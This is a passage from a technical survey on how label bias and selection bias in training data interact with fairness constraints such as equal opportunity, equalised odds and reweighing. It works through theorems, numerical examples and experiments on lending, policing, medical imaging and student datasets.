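The proof seems to need a further condition. It reuses a step from the uniform model, where nobody has a score inside the gap, whereas here the gap is where the classifier abstains. Suppose half of a₀ has a true score of 0.8 and half has 0.2. In a₁, half have 0.8, 15% have two-thirds and the rest have zero. With d at 0.2, the abstaining classifier accepts 80% of the positives in both groups, as the theorem requires. But the most accurate classifier for a₁ also accepts the people at two-thirds, and so accepts all of a₁'s positives. If a₀ is less than a seventh of the population and the bias is negligible, the most accurate way to equalise the two groups'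 rates is to accept everyone in a₀, including the people at 0.2, whom the abstaining classifier rejects. The problem disappears if the classifier abstains on the same share of positives in each group.

Another extension covers restricted families of models, such as short decision trees, in which the best available classifier may not be a cut-off on the true score. Sharma and Deshpande require this classifier to be robust, meaning that it remains the best in its family under any small distortion of each group's scores that has the linear fractional form described earlier. A parameter ε limits the size of the distortion. If nobody is missing, their conditions for equal opportunity reduce to v ≤ ε / r. With ε at 0.05, this allows assessors to mislabel up to a quarter of a₀'s positives if a₀ is a fifth of the population, and up to a tenth if it is half.

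The same theorem applies only when there is very little selection by label. Positives and negatives may both be scarce, but b+ must be within a fraction ε of b−, or 5% in this example. The proof again averages over the original features, so the result is clearest for label bias alone.

### Repeated bias

A hiring record may pass through several prejudiced managers, and a model may train on data that earlier decisions distorted. Sharma and Deshpande represent this by applying the bias to a₀ repeatedly, with each round starting from the previous round's labels. They conclude that recovery must eventually fail if every round removes some of the group's recorded negatives, and they derive a maximum number of rounds.

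That conclusion conflicts with the theorem for a single round. Several rounds have the same effect as one round with other values of b+, b− and v, so the original two inequalities still determine whether the constraint recovers the right classifier. Suppose each round removes a random half of a₀. Nobody's score changes, and both inequalities hold after any number of rounds. For the running example, however, the formula for the maximum number of rounds would allow only one. The proof keeps the weight on the constraint fixed as a₀'s data shrink, but lowering that weight would be enough to keep the right classifier. Ten halvings do, however, leave fewer than one in 1,000 of the group, and a developer could hardly measure its true positive rate from so few people.

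Recovery can fail when people stay in the data and their labels keep getting worse. In the running example, with e = 0.2 and equally large groups, equal opportunity recovers the right classifier until assessors have mislabelled three-quarters of a₀'s positives. If each round mislabels 40% of the positives that are still labelled correctly, the mislabelled share is 40% after one round, 64% after two and 78% after three. The constrained model makes the right decisions after the first two rounds and rejects everyone in both groups after the third. If a₀ were a third of the population, the model would make the right decisions after any number of rounds.

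## Data filtered by past decisions, and shifts in group proportions

In Blum and Stangl's model, equal opportunity can correct for missing data because the positives who remain are a random sample of their group's positives. Past decisions rarely leave a random sample. A bank learns who repays only from the applicants it approved, and it chose them for their income, payment history and other features. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) found selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets it examined, which came from areas such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions.

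### Filtering by features

Suppose a bank's approvals depend on features and group, and on nothing else that predicts repayment. Two applicants with the same features and group then have the same chance of approval, whether or not they would repay. As noted earlier, such selection leaves the scores correct but changes the mix of features. This change can alter a classifier's true positive rate, which selection by group and label cannot do.

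In the high-and-low example, each group has 100 high people with a true score of 0.8 and 100 low people with a true score of 0.2. Suppose the bank approved everyone in group a₁, but only the high people and a quarter of the low people in group a₀. An ordinary model trained on the approved loans learns the correct scores and makes the right decisions for both groups.

A developer who checks equal opportunity on the same loans measures a gap that doesn't exist among all applicants. Group a₀ has 85 approved positives, 80 of them high, so a classifier that accepts everyone high has a measured true positive rate of 94% in a₀ and 80% in a₁. The most accurate way to equalise the rates on these data is to accept only 85 of a₀'s 100 high people, which lowers a₀'s measured rate to 80% (68 of the 85 approved positives). But a₀ has 100 positives among all applicants, so the true positive rate across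 all applicants is 68% in a₀ and 80% in a₁.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining 12-point gap residual unfairness. Their first proposition gives its size. Let F(θ) be the share of a group's positives with a score at or below the cut-off θ, which is the share that the classifier wrongly rejects. Let G(θ) be the same share among approved people only. A classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the approved data has cut-offs θ₁ and θ₀ for which

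G₁(θ₁) = G₀(θ₀)

Among all applicants, the gap in true positive rates is

(1 − F₁(θ₁)) − (1 − F₀(θ₀)) = F₀(θ₀) − F₁(θ₁)

Adding G₁(θ₁) − G₀(θ₀), which is zero, turns this into

gap = (G₁(θ₁) − F₁(θ₁)) − (G₀(θ₀) − F₀(θ₀))

Each bracket is the change in a group's true positive rate from approved people to all applicants. In the example, the rate stays the same in a₁ and falls by 0.12 in a₀, so the gap is 0 − (−0.12) = 0.12. If selection depends on group alone, or on group and label, both brackets and the gap are zero.

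### Who got the benefit of the doubt

The direction of the gap depends on how far down each group's ranking the bank approved applicants. Kallus and Zhou describe this with stochastic dominance, where one set of scores dominates another if, at every cut-off, it has at least as large a share of its scores above the cut-off. In the example, 94% of a₀'s approved positives have high scores, compared with 80% of all its positives, so the approved positives dominate the full set. The bank approved creditworthy people with low scores in a₁ but turned away most of those in a₀. Kallus and Zhou call this "disparate benefit of the doubt".

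They proved that the group given less benefit of the doubt, a₀, is disadvantaged again. Suppose a₁'s approved positives score the same as or lower than all its positives, in the sense of stochastic dominance, while a₀'s approved positives score the same as or higher than all its positives, and the scores differ in at least one group. Then no cut-off classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the approved data has a higher true positive rate for a₀ than for a₁ among all applicants, and at least one has a lower rate for a₀.

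These conditions are strong. A lender that wants to be repaid will approve the higher scorers in both groups, so the approved positives will dominate in both. Kallus and Zhou therefore proved a weaker version, in which only the size of the shift has to differ. If the change in the true positive rate is more favourable to a₁ than to a₀ at every pair of cut-offs within some range, any equal opportunity classifier with both cut-offs in that range disadvantages a₀.

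They illustrated this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half from each group. The disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. The lender wasn't especially prejudiced, because the same formula gave an applicant's chance of approval and their chance of repaying. Even so, any classifier adjusted to have the same true positive rate for both groups on the approved loans, at any value between 0.58 and 0.95, put the disadvantaged group at a disadvantage among all applicants.

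It can also be hard to guess which group will be disadvantaged. In a real dataset of credit card holders, Kallus and Zhou removed the people with the lowest incomes and found that satisfying equal opportunity on the remaining data would disadvantage younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the people with the lowest income per dependent, they found that it would disadvantage older people.

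### Stop and frisk

Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police stopped around 600,000 people in 2011. About 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. They trained a logistic regression on the stop records to predict whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon, and imagined that police would use it to decide whom to stop across the city. The favourable label is innocence, so equal opportunity means that the classifier targets the same share of innocent people in every racial group.

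Using the stop records, they adjusted one classifier to satisfy equal opportunity and another to satisfy equalised odds. They then estimated the error rates for the city's population by reweighting the records to match census figures on race in each police precinct.

| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, city | Equalised odds, stop records | Equalised odds, city |
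|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Both classifiers look perfectly fair on the stop records, but in the city both target a larger share of innocent people in every other group than of innocent white people. The equalised odds classifier misses 20% of people with weapons in every group in the stop records, but in the city it misses 22% of white people with weapons and 12% of White Hispanic people with weapons.

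The reweighting behind the city figures treats residents of a given race and precinct as if they resembled the people police stopped there, including in the 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. This is doubtful, because police presumably stop people who look more suspicious than their neighbours. The figures therefore show how uneven policing across precincts and races affects the metric, but not how officers' choices of whom to stop within a precinct affect it.

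The result also depends on which population the developer has in mind. Fawkes and colleagues point out that a firm with a history of discrimination may put women off applying. Its hiring can then look fair relative to its applicants, and correcting the data on hired people to represent all applicants would not reveal the problem.

Checking a live model on the people it accepts is even less informative. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes that equal opportunity always appears to hold on this data. Everyone in it was accepted, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Filling in the missing labels with predictions introduces a different error. Suppose a lender rejects 60% of a₀ and 20% of a₁, and its predictions overstate the repayment rate of rejected people by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated base rate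 is then 6 points too high for a₀ and 2 points too high for a₁, so the estimated difference between the groups is off by 4 points even though the prediction error is the same in both.

### When past discrimination favours its victims

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the more a past decision-maker discriminated against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the resulting data favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

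The result occurs only if the decision-maker knows something that is not in the data. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants. Among people with the same recorded features, half make a good impression and have a 70% chance of repaying, and half make a bad impression and have a 30% chance. The true score given those features is 0.5 in both a₀ and a₁. The officer approves everyone in a₁, but requires at least a 60% chance of repaying in a₀, so only those who made a good impression are approved. A model trained on the approved loans learns a score of 0.5 for a₁ and 0.7 for a₀.

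To see why this holds in general, write a person's chance of repaying as s + h, where s is the true score and h is the part that only the officer can see. The average of h is zero among people with the same recorded features. An officer with a minimum standard of t approves people for whom h is at least t − s, so

observed score = s + average of h among people with h ≥ t − s

A higher standard removes the people with the lowest values of h, which can only raise the average. The officer's prejudice makes the observed score less accurate and more favourable to a₀.

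Rambachan and Roth develop the argument using police searches, where discrimination adds people to the data. Officers search people who seem likely to carry contraband, so the people they search are riskier than their recorded features suggest. If officers search Black people on weaker suspicion, this gap shrinks for Black people and stays the same for white people. A model trained on the searches then predicts lower risk for Black people than it would if the officers had been unbiased.

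The choice of label can reverse the result. In the loan example, the developer could predict the officer's decision, or count everyone without a loan as having failed to repay.

| Label the model predicts | People in the training data | Score for a₀ | Score for a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | Approved applicants | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Approved by the officer | All applicants | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Approved and repaid | All applicants | 0.35 | 0.50 |

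With either of the last two labels, a₀ does worse as the officer becomes more prejudiced. Counting missing outcomes as failures records 30% of a₀'s positives as negative, which turns selection bias into label bias.

Rambachan and Roth tested these predictions on stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as the hidden information and deleted searches to simulate different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, the model placed fewer of them in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among those searched, but more of them when it predicted either of the other two labels.

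The two papers' results are compatible. Kallus and Zhou interpret their scores under the assumption that past decisions depended only on recorded features. With no hidden information, h is zero for everyone and the observed score equals the true score however prejudiced the officer is, so there is no reversal. Rambachan and Roth study a model with no fairness adjustment, whereas residual unfairness arises when a developer equalises error rates on filtered data. Kallus and Zhou also compare true positive rates between groups, while Rambachan and Roth examine how one group's predictions change as past discrimination increases, without claiming that the resulting model is fair.

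Bias reversal also assumes that the officer judges individuals well and is biased only in holding one group to a different standard. The result still holds if those judgements contain some random error, but Rambachan and Roth warn that discrimination based on stereotypes may lead to different conclusions. If the interview in the example revealed nothing about repayment, rejecting half of a₀ would leave its observed score at 0.5.

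Removing group from the features makes the effect harder to predict. If the other features reveal each person's group, removing it changes nothing. If they reveal it only partly, part of the change in one group's predictions also appears in the other's, and the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

### When only the group proportions change

A simpler kind of shift changes only each group's share of the data. For example, a face dataset may contain too few dark-skinned people, though those it contains are representative. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, ask whether a fairness constraint then makes a model more accurate in the target population, where people will use it. They assume that, for every model, each group's error rate is the same in the training data as in the target population.

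Their Theorem 3.2 concerns a constraint that makes the two groups' error rates equal. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the best model with equal error rates is wrong about 22% of each. If the majority's share of the target population is m, the ordinary model's overall error rate is

0.10 m + 0.30 (1 − m) = 0.30 − 0.20 m

The constrained model's error rate is 0.22 whatever m is. The two are equal when

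m = (0.30 − 0.22) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.4

Above that share, the constraint lowers overall accuracy. In a target population with equal numbers from both groups, the ordinary model makes wrong predictions for 20% of people and the constrained model for 22%. Here the constraint improves overall accuracy only if the training data's minority makes up more than 60% of the target population. A developer may still prefer equal error rates for reasons other than accuracy.

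### The exact condition for recovery

Maity and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for a constraint to recover the best model for the target population (here, the fair distribution P). The condition applies to constraints on error rates within groups, or within each combination of group and label, as in equalised odds. It assumes that the best model under P satisfies the constraint and that developers may use randomised classifiers.

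Let π and π_D list each subgroup's share of P and of the observed distribution, and let R* list the best model's error rate in each subgroup. F is the set of lists of error rates that satisfy the constraint, Π is the projection onto F, and F⊥ contains every list at right angles to F. The constraint recovers R* if and only if

Π(π − π_D) − π ∈ N(R*) + F⊥

N(R*) is the normal cone at R*, the set of vectors u such that u · (R − R*) ≤ 0 for every achievable list of error rates R.

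Rearranging the condition shows that recovery is possible exactly when some list q in F⊥ can be added to the observed subgroup weights π_D so that the right model, R*, has the lowest error under the weights π_D + q. Adding q doesn't change the error of any model that satisfies the constraint. For example, if both groups must have the same error rate, moving weight from one group to the other leaves the average error unchanged.

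When the constraint is equal error rates, the free changes include every possible change in group proportions. The constraint therefore always recovers the best model if that model has equal error rates under P. In the numerical example, the best model does not have equal error rates when m is above 0.4, because the ordinary model then beats every model that does.

Under equalised odds, weight can move freely between groups only among people with the same label. Recovery is certain if the overall share of positives is the same in both distributions, however much the groups' shares of each label have changed. If the overall share of positives has changed, recovery is still possible if the change is small enough.

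In the selection version of the running example, half of a₀'s positives are missing, which leaves 50 positives in a₀ and 100 in a₁, along with 100 negatives in each. Moving weight between the groups gives each 75 positives and 100 negatives. The odds of being positive are then 3 for high people and 3/16 for low people, so the right classifier has the lowest error and equalised odds recovers it. The same calculation for any error rate e and any share of missing positives reproduces the first of Blum and Stangl's inequalities.

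Maity and colleagues tested the theory on the COMPAS reoffending dataset, with four groups defined by gender and race. They trained on the original proportions and tested on data rebalanced to make the groups equally large without changing the overall share of each label. Across 100 runs, enforcing equalised odds raised average accuracy on the rebalanced data from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on data with the original proportions. On the Adult income dataset, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.2% on rebalanced data and fell from 84.7% to 84.3% on data with the original proportions. These gains are small, and the researchers built the target population to fit the theorem.

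The loan data above also violate the theorem's central assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. When a bank filters applicants by their features, a classifier's error rate changes even among people in the same group with the same label.

### The limit on fair representations

A neural network turns its input, such as a medical image, into a set of numbers called a representation, then predicts the label from those numbers. In fair representation learning, the developer trains the network so that the representation contains no information about a person's group, which produces demographic parity.

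*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that no fair representation can be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution. A representation is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. It is harmless if, on the test data, it holds as much information about the label as the full input does.

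The proof divides the input into features that the condition causes, such as the shape of a skin lesion, and features that group membership causes, such as skin colour. An ordinary model uses skin colour only if it helps to predict the label in the training data, so only then is there anything to remove. Removing it does no harm only if skin colour does not help to predict the label in the test data. Both conditions can hold only if the training and test distributions differ.

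One step of the proof assumes that the lesion features are independent of group, which is not always true. The conclusion holds without that step, because a harmless representation must preserve each person's score. If the representation is independent of group, the scores must be too, so an ordinary model that keeps only the scores has no group information to remove. Both this argument and the original proof assume that ordinary training discards irrelevant information, which it may not do when data are scarce.

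Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, covering 11 combinations of dataset and group. When training and test data came from the same distribution, models with fair representations were about as accurate as ordinary models, or less accurate, for both groups in every combination.

The researchers then biased the training data and tested on the original data, a setting where the theorem does not rule out improvement. In one version they removed half of one group's positives, and in another they relabelled half of them as negative, as in the selection and label versions of the running example. Fair representations helped little in either case. They helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the researchers had blurred half of its positive images and group membership was also easy to detect from the images.

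How easily an image reveals group membership varies widely. Jones and Glocker (2025) measured this in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models predicted sex with a score of 0.64 from one set of eye scans and 0.99 from one set of chest X-rays. When Jones and Glocker mislabelled a quarter of one group's positives, ordinary models became significantly less accurate only on datasets with scores above 0.9. On the lower-scoring datasets, the model could not easily treat the groups differently, so the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. This helps explain why removing group information did more harm than good on those datasets.

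### Bounding the influence of features

Features can affect label bias, as with the foreign-sounding names mentioned earlier, and they can also affect selection. Favier and Calders illustrate the effect on selection with police who patrol Black neighbourhoods heavily and so collect more data on residents there than on Black people in mostly white areas. If features could influence bias without limit, almost any observed data would be compatible with almost any fair distribution, so Favier and Calders propose three ways to limit that influence, as a starting point for future work.

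Let B be 1 if bias changes or removes a person's record, and 0 otherwise. The proposals are:

1. P(B | x, a, y) ≤ e^ε P(B | a, y). This borrows its form from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what published data reveal about any individual.
2. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient between B and x, given a and y, is below ε. The coefficient is the highest correlation obtainable between any function of B and any function of the features.
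3. P( |P(B = 1 | x, a, y) − P(B = 1 | a, y)| ≥ δ ) ≤ ε. This allows the features to change the chance of bias by δ or more, but only for a small share of people.

Suppose assessors mislabel 55% of a₀'s high positives and 30% of its low ones. The average is still 50%, as in the label version, because 80 of the group's 100 positives are high. The observed scores are 0.36 and 0.14 instead of 0.4 and 0.1. A developer who assumes that mislabelling doesn't depend on features doubles the observed scores and gets 0.72 and 0.28, when the true scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

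Low positives keep their label 70% of the time, compared with an average of 50%, so the differential privacy bound requires e^ε to be at least 1.4. At 1.4, the bound ensures that no doubled score is more than 1.4 times the true score. The correlation bound requires ε to be above 0.2. With δ at 0.1, the third bound counts only the low positives, which make up 20% of the group's positives, as exceptions.

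The bounds treat small subgroups differently. Suppose assessors mislabel 10% of a₀'s positives on average, but mislabel every positive with a foreign-sounding name, and such people make up 1% of the group's positives. This satisfies the third bound with ε = 0.01 if the developer applies the bound within the group's positives. It satisfies the differential privacy bound only if e^ε is at least 10, which is too loose for us to infer much about anyone's score.

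## Experiments in which the fair labels are known

An ordinary benchmark splits one dataset into training and test data, so any bias in the training labels is in the test labels too. The right classifier can then score worse than one that rejects everyone, as in the earlier example of 400 people.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan added label bias to the outcomes recorded in the COMPAS reoffending data, then trained several classifiers that differed only in how strongly they enforced demographic parity. The classifiers closer to parity were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

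Most comparisons of fairness methods rely on biased test labels. Legast and colleagues reviewed nine earlier comparisons and found only two that included data with a separate, fairer set of labels. Researchers can get both biased and fairer labels by simulating the data, adding bias to real data that they treat as fair, or asking people to judge cases whose outcomes are already known.

### Six models on simulated data

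Wick and colleagues generated features, a group, a fair label and a biased label for each simulated person. Neither the features nor the fair label depended on group, so the fair distribution had equal base rates and satisfied WAE. They compared six models:

- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels;
- an ordinary classifier trained on the fair labels, as an ideal;
- random labels drawn at the biased rates, as a minimum;
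- a classifier trained after reweighing;
- a classifier with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average scores on the training data;
- a classifier with the same penalty, computed on separate unlabelled data that had no selection bias.

They measured fairness as the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, so 1 means demographic parity. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. They averaged all results over ten random datasets.

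With label bias alone, the models that came close to parity were more accurate on the fair labels than the ordinary classifier, and the difference grew as the bias increased. This fits the theorem that label bias leaves the true scores with a DPD of zero when base rates are equal. A random classifier also satisfies parity, as Wick and colleagues point out, so parity alone does not guarantee accuracy. Enforcing it helped here because the biased labels still contained information about who merited a positive label.

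In the COMPAS data, recorded reoffending rates differ between groups. Wick and colleagues first removed people from the test set until the rates were equal, and the results resembled those of the simulation. When they kept the original rates, enforcing parity lowered accuracy under mild label bias and raised it under severe label bias. Equal rates were the wrong target in that case, but they were closer to the truth than the most heavily biased labels.

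The selection experiment fixed label bias at 20% and made positive examples less and less likely to belong to the disadvantaged group. The ordinary classifier became increasingly unfair to that group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data both overcompensated, favouring the disadvantaged group and losing accuracy as selection bias grew. The classifier with the penalty on unlabelled data kept a ratio close to 1 throughout and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier.

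The two penalised classifiers used the same formula and differed only in the sample they computed it on, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of the theorem that explains the overshoot. The result agrees with the theorem.

The overshoot after reweighing is harder to explain. Favier and colleagues first attribute it to the same cause, then write that reweighing dealt with selection bias as they had predicted, and these statements can't both be right. In theory, reweighing recovers the right classifier when the only problem is missing positives, and the constant label bias doesn't obviously account for the difference. Suppose group a₀ in the high-and-low example loses half of its positives and assessors mislabel a fifth of the rest. A reweighed model would then give a₀ an average score of 0.49 in the full population, slightly below a₁'s 0.5.

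### Five methods, and a failed prediction

Favier and colleagues also ran a simulation, using methods from the open-source library AIF360. They drew each person's group and label independently, which made the base rates equal, and then drew each feature separately, conditional on the group and label. Unlike Wick and colleagues, they did not impose WAE. They added increasing amounts of label or selection bias to the training data, tested the models on fair data and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

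Favier and colleagues compared four fairness methods with a baseline random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's output, and it penalises the first model when the second succeeds. This kept the disparity low and gave the best overall performance under label bias, but under selection bias it disadvantaged one group and performed worse. Both results match the theory, since the method pushes the disparity of its output towards zero on whatever data it receives.

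A method that learns a fair representation had a similar but weaker pattern of disparity. Its predictions were poor under both kinds of bias.

Increasing the bias had comparatively little effect on the disparate impact remover, which adjusts each feature separately to make the groups look more alike. Favier and colleagues suspect that their simulation suited this method because they had also generated the features separately.

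Reweighing did worse than the researchers expected under selection bias, the problem it should be able to reverse. They had no theoretical explanation, but suggested that a random forest might respond less to the weights than other models do.

### How much data recovery takes

Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested it on finite samples in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. They simulated a population with a 20% minority (r = 0.2 in the earlier notation). Each person had three random features, which a separate rule for each group turned into a label. The researchers flipped each label with a probability of 40% (e = 0.4), then deleted a growing share of the minority's positives from the training data.

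Akpinar and colleagues leave out a term when they restate Blum and Stangl's condition, and their version is always satisfied. Their simulation also satisfies the original condition, so with unlimited data an equalised odds constraint should recover the best classifier at every level of bias they tested.

They trained a logistic regression with seven parameters, with and without the constraint, and counted how often its predictions matched those of the best classifier. The table gives the constrained model's average agreement over 50 runs and all levels of bias. The values in the middle column follow from the set-up, in which half of the minority has a positive label.

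| People in the training data before deletion | Minority positives left if 90% are missing | Average agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 3 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | about 30 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | about 300 | 98.2% |

With 300 people and 90% of the minority's positives missing, the method had to equalise true positive rates using about three people, and the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of the minority. With 3,000 people, the unconstrained model was still closer to the best classifier when at most 20% of the positives were missing. With 30,000, the constrained model was closer at almost every level of bias.

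Akpinar and colleagues conclude that many real applications have too little data, or too little bias, for the constraint to be worth using. The model has only seven parameters, and they expect more complex models to need more data.

They then relaxed the theorem's assumptions one at a time, using training data on 30,000 people. Unequal base rates reduced the constrained model's agreement with the best classifier the most. With 40% of the minority's positives missing and base rates of 0.5 in the minority and 0.8 in the majority, the two agreed on 42.3% of the minority, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The best classifier has a true positive rate of 60% in the minority and about 86% in the majority, so it violates equalised odds even on fair data, and the constraint rules it out.

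In theory, deleting minority members regardless of their label leaves the group's scores unchanged. But agreement fell to 69.4% of the minority when 99% of the group was deleted, because only about 60 members remained. It stayed above 90% when fewer members were deleted.

Akpinar and colleagues also varied the minority's label noise while keeping the majority's at 40%. The constrained model agreed less with the best classifier on the minority as the gap between the two noise levels grew. This matches the earlier result that equalised odds fails under mislabelling. With 40% noise in one group and 20% in the other, the best classifier's measured true positive rates are 60% and 80%, so it violates the constraint.

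The last test replaced one of the three features with zero for some minority members. Agreement stayed above 95% for most amounts of missing data, but dropped to 63.5% when the feature was missing for the whole minority, because no fairness constraint can restore information that the features no longer contain.

### Bias added to real data

Simulated features may be simpler than real ones, so Legast and colleagues started from real student records. In Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, they compared three methods. Their longer 2026 study covers eight methods and uses four datasets:

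| Dataset | People | Disadvantaged group | Its share | Its pass rate minus the other group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese school course | 649 | Boys | 40.9% | −5.7 points |
| Same course, balanced | 532 | Boys | 50% | 0 |
| Online science course | 7,040 | Men | 81.7% | −2.5 points |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | Men | 11.6% | −2.6 points |

To create label bias, the researchers lowered the disadvantaged group's scores and reapplied the pass mark. This differs from the theorems, which assume that every positive in a group is equally likely to be mislabelled. Here, students who had barely passed were much more likely to be relabelled as fails than students with top marks.

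The experiments used several kinds of selection bias, including the self-selection described earlier, in which the disadvantaged group's low scorers tend to drop out. In another kind, called malicious selection, the data lost positives from the disadvantaged group and negatives from the other group. This is the closest match to the theorem about two groups, because it works in opposite directions in the two groups.

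Besides reweighing, they tested massaging and unawareness. Massaging changes the labels of people close to the decision boundary until both groups have the same share of positives. Unawareness removes group membership from the features. The remaining five methods adjust the trained model's predictions. Three of them are versions of reject option classification, which changes the model's least confident predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group.

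The table summarises Legast and colleagues' verdicts, which leave out the most extreme levels of bias. The researchers tested every model on the undistorted labels. "Restores" means the results came close to those of a model trained on fair data.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Massaging | Helps | Adds serious unfairness | Adds serious unfairness |
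| Unawareness | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Restores | Adds serious unfairness | Adds serious unfairness |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Adds serious unfairness |
| Reject option, average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No help or some harm |
| Equalised odds post-processing | No help or some harm | No help or some harm | No help or some harm |
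| Calibrated equalised odds | No help or some harm | Adds serious unfairness | Adds serious unfairness |

Massaging and the parity version of reject option classification both aim for a DPD of zero on the available data. They helped under label bias but overshot under malicious selection, as the theory predicts. In the online science course, the overshoot grew with the level of bias. When people are missing from the data, massaging also creates label bias, because it changes remaining labels that are correct.

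Under self-selection, massaging and reject option classification widened the gap they were supposed to close. The men or boys who remained in the data appeared to be ahead, but these methods can only change labels or predictions in favour of the group treated as disadvantaged, which was still the men or boys.

Reweighing worked well under both kinds of selection, as theory predicts. Legast and colleagues also used random forests, which makes Favier and colleagues' explanation for their disappointing result less convincing. Tree depth might explain why the two results differ, though neither study tested this. Legast and colleagues limited their trees to six levels and required at least ten people in each final branch. If a tree keeps splitting until every final branch contains only one label, each branch predicts that label whatever the weights are.

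Unawareness did well because the label hardly depended on group in the original data. It had trouble only when label bias affected most of the dataset, and the high-and-low example helps to explain why. A model that isn't given group as an input learns an average of both groups' observed scores. In the label version, high people have an observed score of 0.4 in a₀ and 0.8 in a₁. If a₀ makes up 81.7% of the data, as men do in the science course, the average is 0.47 and the model rejects everyone. If a₀ makes up 11.6%, as in the social science course, the average is 0.75 and the model makes the right decisions.

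The science course also shows how a conventional benchmark can mislead. Massaging, unawareness and equalised odds post-processing seemed to work well under label bias when evaluated on the biased labels, but the fair labels showed that all three had lost a great deal of accuracy. The parity and equal opportunity versions of reject option classification did best on the fair labels, although they had looked poor on the biased ones.

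Legast and colleagues then made prediction harder by removing the features that described students' online activity, leaving nine of the 17 features. Selection bias then made ordinary models noticeably less fair, which agrees with the earlier calculation that informative features protect models from this effect.

On these reduced datasets, excluding the disadvantaged group from the training data worked better than training on the members who remained after self-selection. The resulting models were at least as good overall as models trained on the complete fair data. This is possible when WAE holds, because a model can learn everything it needs about one group from data on the other. Excluding the group did not work on the much smaller school datasets, where it left too few students.

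Legast and colleagues found that several methods improved both accuracy and every fairness measure when tested on fair labels. They present this as evidence that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. The finding depends on their datasets, which they chose because the groups already had similar pass rates. Wick and colleagues' COMPAS results show that enforcing parity can reduce accuracy on the reference labels when base rates differ.

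### Bias that came from people

Researchers who add bias themselves also choose its form. Malicious selection removes people according to group and label, which is exactly the process that reweighing can reverse. Reweighing's success in that test confirms that it works when its assumption holds, but the test does not measure how often the assumption holds in practice. The studies above also mostly add one kind of bias at a time, and real data may contain several.

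The starting data may be biased too. Akpinar and colleagues recommend using their tool only on synthetic data unless the user understands the biases in a real dataset very well. Without that understanding, the experiment measures the effect of adding bias to already biased data, and the user has to assume that the original bias behaves the same way. Legast and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with the Portuguese school data, in which girls did slightly better than boys. Removing boys at random should do no harm beyond the loss of data, but it lowered accuracy more here than in the balanced version of the dataset.

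Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected biased labels from people instead. They started from records of students' studies, free time and exam results, and took the exam results as the fair labels. They argue that an exam gives every student a chance to prove their ability, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets one. They asked participants to predict the students' grades from limited information. They expected stereotypes about lazy or immature boys to influence the answers, and a preliminary study confirmed a bias against boys. In the full paper, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), they argue that simulated data are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

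These labels reflect ordinary error as well as prejudice. A participant who knows little about a student will often be wrong without being biased, which accounts for part of the difference between predicted and actual results. The prejudices of participants in an experiment may also differ from those of teachers or employers.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the dataset in *ABCFair* to compare ten fairness methods. They trained the models on the participants' predictions and tested them on the exam results, which they describe as less biased rather than unbiased. Legast and colleagues report that, in both this comparison and Lenders and Calders' experiments, some methods that did well on biased labels did worse on fair ones.

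The dataset has only 856 students, so small differences between ten methods could easily be due to chance. Defrance and colleagues therefore also used five US census datasets of 620,000 to 3.2 million people, but these have only one set of labels. The evidence from real data is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Lenders and Calders took their records from the same Portuguese source as Legast and colleagues' school data.

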